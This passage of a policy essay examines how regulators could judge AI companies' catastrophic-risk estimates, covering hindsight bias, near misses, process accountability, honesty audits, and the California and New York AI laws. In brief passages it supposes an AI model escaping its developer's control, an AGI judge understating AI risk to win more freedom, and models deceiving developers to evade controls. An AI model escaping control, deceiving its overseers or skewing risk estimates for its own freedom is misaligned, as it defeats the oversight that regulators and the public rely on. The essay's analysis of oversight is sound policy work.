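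*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings of the decision between success and failure was 0.77 standard deviations in one version and 1.1 in another. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64, though that estimate is imprecise. Outcome bias is therefore well established, at least for short stories about surgery.

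### How much hindsight changes a probability

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students read a short account of a real but obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read which outcome had supposedly occurred. Students who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Across all the events, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points.

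Other students learned the outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the effect was 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome. These results suggest that a regulator can't count on a panel to disregard an outcome it already knows.

Later evidence is less consistent. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a successful 2021 replication with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but also two less prominent attempts, from 2024 and 2025, that failed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on the task and on how well people know the subject.

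Even a moderate hindsight effect can change a verdict when the decision is close. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the students who acted as city planners chose to hire one. Other students acted as jurors after a flood and were given practically the same testimony, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

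Hindsight may not explain the whole difference, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But the jurors also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood. A panel of professionals might not do better than students. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 study that found hindsight bias in judges.

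### A panel that only ever sees survival

Most of these experiments compare a disaster with a good outcome. A panel judging an extinction forecast always does so after people have survived, so hindsight can only make the earlier danger seem smaller. In a follow-up that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had to events that they thought hadn't happened. Panelists who once feared extinction might similarly remember being less worried than they were.

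Fischhoff's first experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Learning that an outcome had occurred approximately doubled the odds people gave it. If survival has the same effect on the panel, a 10% risk, or 9 to 1 odds of survival, will look like 18 to 1, or a 5.3% risk. The table shows what an honest report would then cost a company, compared with a fine based on the outcome.

| Risk that the evidence supported | Panel's verdict | Fine for an honest report, set by the panel | Fine for an honest report, set by the outcome |
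|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | $25 | $100 |
| 10% | 5.3% | $2,244 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 25% | $22,500 | $160,000 |

So a biased panel is still much better than no panel. The true distortion may be smaller than in the table, because Fischhoff found that unlikely outcomes changed people's estimates most, and survival is the likely outcome by most estimates.

The choice of panelists could matter more than hindsight, given how far apart AI experts and superforecasters remained in the 2022 tournament. A company that believes the risk is 3% but expects a panel of skeptics will report something like 0.4%. It might also lobby for skeptical panelists, since nobody could show that their verdict was wrong. Fischhoff makes this point about the danger of thermonuclear war in the 1960s, which someone can put at zero, 7% or 98.6% because history has refuted only an estimate of 100%.

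### The L'Aquila trial

Survivable disasters can push judges the other way. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public. As Lerch and colleagues recount, a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015, but the official's sentence, reduced to two years on an earlier appeal, stood.

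It is impossible to tell from the trial how much the deaths influenced the court, because no second court judged the same conduct without an earthquake. But nobody would have held a trial if the earthquake hadn't happened. Scientists who learn from such cases have a reason to warn too often, which is the forecaster's dilemma with the added risk of prison.

A regulator could remove some of that pressure by convening a panel after quiet decades as well as after disasters. Suppose the panel doubles the odds of whatever happened. If the evidence supported a 10% risk of a survivable disaster, the panel would say 18% after the disaster and 5.3% after a quiet decade, so the company would expect an average verdict of 6.6%. If the risk were extinction, no panel could meet after the disaster, so the only verdict the company could face would be 5.3%.

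### Near misses

Experts who judge a forecast after a decade without a catastrophe may have better evidence than the mere fact that none occurred. Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control and fails to do serious harm only because a server happens to crash. This is a near miss, an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organizations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses, so the design can separate the effect of the near misses from that of the failure rate. They also distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, so a manager may know the correct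 probability and still worry less than she should.

In a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took more risks (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People could also see the same event as a disaster that almost happened, which would give them a reason to be more careful. But they find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming, according to *Interpreting near misses*, an AIHA article for workplace safety professionals.

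Harmless escapes can sometimes justify reassurance. Suppose the panel is unsure whether a model escapes in 20% of years or 2%, and whether the safeguards outside the company stop 99% of escapes or only half. One harmless escape within a year favors the higher escape rate by a factor of ten and the better safeguards by a factor of only about two. After four harmless escapes, the evidence favors the better safeguards by a factor of about 15. A panel should therefore estimate separately how often things go wrong and how often something stops them. If it asks only whether anyone was hurt, it will miss how often things go wrong.

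If a company expects the panel to treat near misses as warnings, it also has a new reason to hide them from the panel.

### Hiding the outcome from the panel

For a survivable accident, the regulator could send the company's evidence to experts who don't know what happened next. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal to split trials in two, so that jurors decide whether a defendant was careless before they learn about the harm. They doubt that it would work fully, because jurors can guess from the trial itself that an accident happened. A regulator could avoid that clue by randomly selecting reports for review, whether or not an accident followed.

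Every panelist will know that humanity survived, but the regulator could try to hide which file is real by mixing it with invented ones about fictional companies, some ending in disaster. It would then ask the panelists for the probability of disaster in each. Panelists who can't recognize the real file can't assume that it ended well. Disguising it would be hard, though, since experts will remember a leading AI company's best-known models.

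The regulator could also give two panels the same invented file with different endings and measure how much the ending changes their estimates. If an ending without a disaster halves the estimated odds of one, the regulator could double the odds in the panel's verdict on the real case. This correction assumes that panelists react to their own survival as they do to a disaster-free ending in an invented file.

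Another remedy is to have the panel meet early. If the hazard is 1% a year, a panel due to meet after one year has a 1% chance of never meeting, compared with 9.6% for one due after ten. An early panel also can't know how the remaining nine years turn out. But it has less time to uncover what the company hid, which was the main reason to wait.

A sealed file would stop panelists from confusing what the company knew when it reported with what researchers have learned since. On the day it reports, the company would deposit its test results and internal risk estimates with an independent archive, and the panel would open them later. The company could still leave out its worst results. The regulator could punish omissions that later came to light, but this would be judging the company's conduct more than the risk estimate it reported, which is a form of process accountability.

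### What reduces the bias in experiments

Telling people about hindsight bias does little. Kamin and Rachlinski had a judge warn some of their jurors about it and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski note that more successful studies made people write down reasons why something else might have happened.

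Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Either nothing happens, or a flood kills a worker and two children. Without any remedy, people who read about the flood rated its earlier probability 0.66 standard deviations higher than people who read the other ending.

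When participants estimated the probability before learning the ending, the gap fell only to 0.57, and the improvement could have been due to chance. This remedy worked somewhat better in a second story about a speeding driver. When participants were shown both possible endings and then told which one occurred, the remaining gap in probability was no longer statistically significant. The best remedy was an expert witness who stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. This reduced the gap to 0.10, although more than half of the participants still gave a figure above 5%.

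The regulator can't use the best remedy, because the expert's number is what he wants the panel to produce. He could use the second-best remedy, which is to make panelists study a detailed account of how the quiet decade might have ended in extinction. That would probably reduce hindsight bias, but a vivid enough account could also make them overestimate the danger.

### Letting advanced AI settle the question

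Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, has proposed that forecasters answer hard questions now and that evaluators settle them soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The evaluators could use AGI to reason and run simulations far beyond what people can do today, which Gooen thinks could make judging cheaper and more accurate. He suggests settling the questions only if AGI arrives within a set period, such as 30 years, and sees a more than 20% chance that legal contracts would still hold for a meaningful time after it arrives.

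Metaculus' forecasting contest *Five Years After AGI* (2024) already has 33 questions about what the world will look like in that period. Those questions only cover what will happen, whereas Gooen's evaluators could also judge what people should have believed.

One critic objected that the prize might be worthless whatever happened, since AGI could kill everyone or create such abundance that nobody would need the money. Gooen replied that people would probably still care about their share of a much larger economy, and that those who expected to care could buy claims from those who didn't.

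Another critic compared the chance that the questions never settle to a tax on making good forecasts, and thought the long wait would drive away professionals. Gooen answered with an example in which there is a 50% chance that everyone dies in a week, and $50 invested now pays $70 in two weeks. The expected payment is only $35, but the investment is still worthwhile for someone who wouldn't otherwise have spent the $50 within the week. This answer is less convincing when applied to a forecaster's time, because she could spend that time now on something she enjoys.

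A chain of markets, each of which settles on the price in next year's market, would not always shorten the wait. Only the last market would depend on the evaluators. But if all the prices were wrong together for five years, each market would pay a trader who knew better at the next wrong price, and she would have to keep her money in until the end to profit from being right. Gooen gave his idea only about a 2% chance of being considered useful within ten years.

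Like a human panel, an AGI could conclude that the extinction risk in 2026 had been 10% even though everyone survived, so a forecaster who expected that verdict wouldn't report zero. But the evaluators, like the human panel, would have to judge what the evidence supported in 2026 and ignore what they had learned from AGI's arrival.

Forecasters would also have to trust the judge. Gooen acknowledges that future authorities might have values and ways of reasoning so different from ours that their answers would seem useless. An AGI asked about the danger of AI could also have a stake in the answer, if a low estimate would persuade people to give it more freedom. A forecaster who expected the AGI to understate the risk would do best by understating it too.

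## Judging how an estimate was made instead of how things turned out

A regulator who doesn't trust any future judge can examine how the company arrived at its estimate, starting on the day it reports. Psychologists call this process accountability, to distinguish it from outcome accountability, in which people answer for how things turned out.

Suppose two AI companies estimate the chance of a serious but survivable accident within a year. One reports 2%, the other reports 0.1%, and no accident happens. The second company does better when judged on outcomes, with a Brier score of 0.000001 against 0.0004 (lower is better). But an inspector who read both companies' files would rate the first company's process far better. It ran every test it had planned, asked three teams for separate estimates and reported the middle one. At the second company, the safety team had estimated 3%, and a manager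 deleted two failed tests and changed the figure to 0.1% the night before publication.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, quote a 2007 directive under which American intelligence analysts are judged mainly on process. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and express their uncertainty properly. Accuracy comes last on the list, with a caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish. Supporters of this approach think it unfair to punish analysts for events outside their control. They also point out that people learn to manipulate outcome measures. When division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at a cost to the company as a whole.

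### What the experiments found

Most of the early experiments favored process accountability, which means judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested ways to stop people from putting more money into failing investments, and process accountability was among the three that worked best. That finding may not be reliable, because other researchers later repeated the experiment, then tried again with more participants and stronger instructions, and found no effect of accountability either time.

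In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people gave better calibrated probabilities when they were held accountable for how they made their estimates. Events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review this and similar studies in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014) and doubt that the results carry over to real organizations. Laboratory participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to prepare for any objection, whereas employees often know and can simply follow the approved procedure. The experimenters may also have treated the groups judged on process with more respect, by interviewing them about their thinking while some groups judged on outcomes only received a bonus.

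Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 to find when accountability weakens people's biases, when it strengthens them and when it does nothing. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that only quite specialized forms of accountability help. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They also must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said. An AI company that reports to a regulator meets few of these conditions. It knows the regulator will allow a launch at a reported risk of 1%, and it may have years of public statements to defend.

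The type of task also matters. de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, found that process accountability improved judgments in simple tasks but not in complex ones. Estimating extinction risk is a complex task. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit from making people justify how they judged.

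The experiment most similar to risk reporting is a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months from August 2014, described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 1,850 people the same 90-minute training and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by the following June. They judged some forecasters on accuracy, some on process, and the rest on both equally. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated each participant's written reasons.

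| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | How often readers changed their own forecast after seeing the written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Individual forecasters did about equally well under outcome and mixed accountability. The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations, and readers in all conditions who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time. A regulator who has to act on someone else's estimate might value such explanations almost as much as accuracy.

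Chang and colleagues point out that their forecasters could learn from more than 130 questions with clear answers. Someone who forecasts extinction never gets an answer to learn from, so outcome accountability would lose the advantage it had in the tournament. But the experiments measured how well people judged, and the forecasters had no product to launch. The results are therefore little evidence of whether process accountability would keep a company honest when it could gain a billion dollars by lying.

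### Comparing the report with the company's files

Honesty is easier to check than accuracy. Nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction was 5%, but inspectors can find out whether a company that published 0.1% had been telling its board 5%. They can look at internal forecasts, messages between staff, test results and the decisions that managers based on them. Such a search could test claims like Coxon's accusation that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

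Tobacco companies left this kind of evidence. According to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cigarette manufacturers paid in 1954 for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and in 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement that cost an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that disclosure isn't enough without independent verification.

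Anyone who read the tobacco files could see that the companies' public and private accounts disagreed, even without knowing the exact risk of lung cancer. But people sued because they had already fallen ill. A regulator worried about extinction needs the power to inspect internal files before anyone is hurt.

The regulator also has to decide whose belief counts. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, and a colleague may put it at 0.1%. Whatever number their employer published, an inspector could find an email from someone who disagreed. The regulator can avoid this by asking for facts, such as the figure the board saw when it approved a launch, or the highest, lowest and middle estimates among the safety staff. If the board saw 5% and the company reports that the board saw 0.1%, the company has lied, even if 0.1% is closer to the true risk.

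### Penalties that don't wait for the catastrophe

A fine for lying about internal estimates doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens, so the company can't reduce it by reporting zero risk. The fine also keeps nearly all of its deterrent effect if the inspectors come within a year, as an early panel would.

Suppose a false report is worth $1 billion to the company, and the inspector has a one-in-four chance of exposing it. Any fine above $4 billion makes the lie unprofitable if the company can pay it. An honest company pays nothing, whereas under the fine based on the Brier score, a company that honestly reported 5% would have owed about $1.56 billion because humanity survived.

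Concealment needs a penalty at least as heavy as the one for lying, or a company that has lied will be better off destroying the evidence. Abaluck, whose automated forecasters would depend on complete records, proposes large civil fines, loss of permission to train or release advanced models, and criminal charges. He also proposes regular audits to check that the records are complete. Criminal charges might be the best deterrent for a chief executive who plans to leave in four years, because she would remain liable after she left.

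Staff can expose what inspectors miss. If 20 employees know about a hidden estimate, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The fine must then exceed about $1.6 billion. If only three people know, the chance falls to 14% and the fine must exceed $7 billion. Legal protection makes each employee more likely to report a hidden estimate, but it also gives the company a reason to tell fewer employees.

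### Companies that never write a number down

A company's easiest defense is to have no internal estimate. If nobody writes down an estimate of 5%, no internal document contradicts a public estimate of 0.1%. Managers can talk about the danger instead of writing about it, and lawyers can tell researchers to describe test results without drawing conclusions about extinction. Penalties for false statements may encourage this. One objection raised in the discussion of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives AI companies an incentive to avoid the subject altogether.

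The regulator could make the record compulsory. Before each launch, ten employees who worked on the model would each send the regulator a probability and a page of reasons, without showing their managers. A missing estimate would block the launch. Employees with shares in the company would still have a reason to give low numbers, and managers could choose ten optimists, so the regulator should pick the names. All ten could still lie, but the company would then need ten people to keep the secret, and any of them might later leave and talk.

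A company's decisions can also be evidence of what it believes. Suppose a company reports a 0.01% risk of an accident that would cost it $10 billion, then spends $100 million on a safeguard that halves the risk. At 0.01%, the safeguard would save it an expected $500,000. The purchase makes financial sense only if the risk is at least 2%. The company might have had other reasons to buy it, such as reassuring customers or protecting the public, so the purchase is only weak evidence that it lied. It is also dangerous for a regulator to use this evidence, because if he punishes companies whose precautions look too expensive for their reported risk, some will cut the precautions.

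### California and New York

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier AI law passed in September, covers risks far smaller than extinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law doesn't require developers to include a probability in either document.

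The state can punish a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith during the bill's passage. This exemption is sensible because it protects a company that was honest but wrong. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. If a false report is worth $1 billion to a company, the state would have to prove a thousand violations before the fines matched the profit.

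A vague report makes a violation harder to prove. A company that writes "we consider the risk low" while its safety team estimates 2% can argue that 2% is low. That defense would be much weaker if the company had to publish a number.

Employees are protected if they go to the state attorney general or a federal authority because they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. They don't have to show that a disaster is likely, so evidence that the company misled the public should be enough. But legislators removed contractors from this protection and made the summaries of internal-use risks confidential, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. An employee can't compare her company's summary with what she knows unless someone shows it to her.

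Developers also have to report serious incidents. Mayer Brown (2025) lists one kind in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and thereby increases catastrophic risk. The report must be dated and explain why the incident qualifies. If the company then publicly claims that its controls have never failed, the state already has evidence to the contrary. For some other kinds of incident, legislators limited reporting to cases of actual harm, so near misses of those kinds leave no such record. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had recommended that developers report near misses too.

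New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act doesn't require a probability estimate, though the office might be able to ask for one later. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

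### Europe, Congress and the companies' own rules

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to requiring a number. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a percentage. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for giving it misleading information, among other things. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, which would deter a lie worth $1 billion if the chance of discovery were above two thirds.

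Some companies go beyond what the law requires, but they too mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) called the risk from its models very low but not completely negligible, which could mean 1% or 0.001%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. An inspector can check each step of a safety case against the files, even if it contains no overall probability. OpenAI enforces these rules itself, so an outsider has little to punish unless the company misrepresents what it did. Misrepresentation could violate California's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

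OpenAI has also proposed a federal law, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Companies would evaluate severe risks and explain why the remaining risks are under control. A government center would evaluate each model before release, but it couldn't stop the release, and the company could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. A few days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

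Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models without anyone having to state a probability. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would probably improve honesty the most, since they could hear what employees say as well as read what they write.

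### Paperwork and conformity

Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can decay into bureaucratic ritual, with "Potemkin-village facades" of rigor that deflect awkward questions. AI companies could easily build such a facade. Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer that wrote an undemanding framework would therefore pass. The audit also wouldn't check whether the public report was complete, or whether the company had good reasons for blacking out passages.

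Khan proposes that companies file a full version confidentially with a regulator and let someone outside the company settle disputes over what to remove from the public version. The regulator could also keep secret which claims it will check. Secrecy alone may not achieve much. Chang and colleagues didn't tell forecasters the exact formula for the process score, and the process group still came last. But a company can't satisfy an honesty check by producing more documents, because each one has to agree with the public report.

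Conformity is harder to prevent. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) predicts that people who know the approved method will use it even when it is defective, because nobody can blame them. The paper treats this as one of two opposite errors, the other being to stray too far from the rules. If every AI company adopts the same method and it always yields a risk of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks only the method will approve all of their reports, and a researcher who believes the risk is 20% for a reason the method ignores will look careless.

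The regulator can reduce the damage by reviewing honesty and method separately. He would require the company to publish its highest internal estimate along with the official one, and would punish the company for leaving out the internal estimate, whatever he thought of the researcher's reasoning. Other experts could then judge whether she had noticed something the standard method misses.

### Who checks the reviewers

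AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and pay better. Khan worries that an agency that keeps updating its own standards will always be open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Private auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest if the company they audit hires them. Tetlock and Mellers describe subtler failures in intelligence agencies, where reviewers miss errors because they all think alike or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them.

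The government could choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on all developers and rotate them between companies. It could also do the audits itself, which Khan thinks might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. No experiment has compared these arrangements for AI companies. Reviewing honesty requires less technical skill than reviewing the estimate, because an inspector doesn't have to understand how a model works to notice that the board saw a different number.

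### Testing the process against something observable

A process is worth following only if it leads to better estimates, and people have to look at outcomes to establish that. Chang and colleagues used three years of scored forecasts to decide which habits to reward. No one can do the same for extinction. Regulators can reward methods that have worked for cyberattacks and laboratory accidents, but they have to assume that those methods also work for extinction. Proxy events are limited by the same untested link to extinction.

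Honesty checks don't depend on that assumption, because people can observe whether an inspection finds what a company hid. With the help of a few trusted employees, the regulator could plant 20 invented memos that contradict a company's report, then see how many the auditors find. If they find 12, he can estimate the chance of discovery at 60% and set the fine for a lie worth $1 billion to the company above $1.67 billion. Because 20 memos is a small sample, the true rate could be as low as 36%, so a cautious regulator would set the fine above $2.8 billion. Executives will probably hide evidence better than he hides his memos, and he will never find an estimate that an executive kept to herself.
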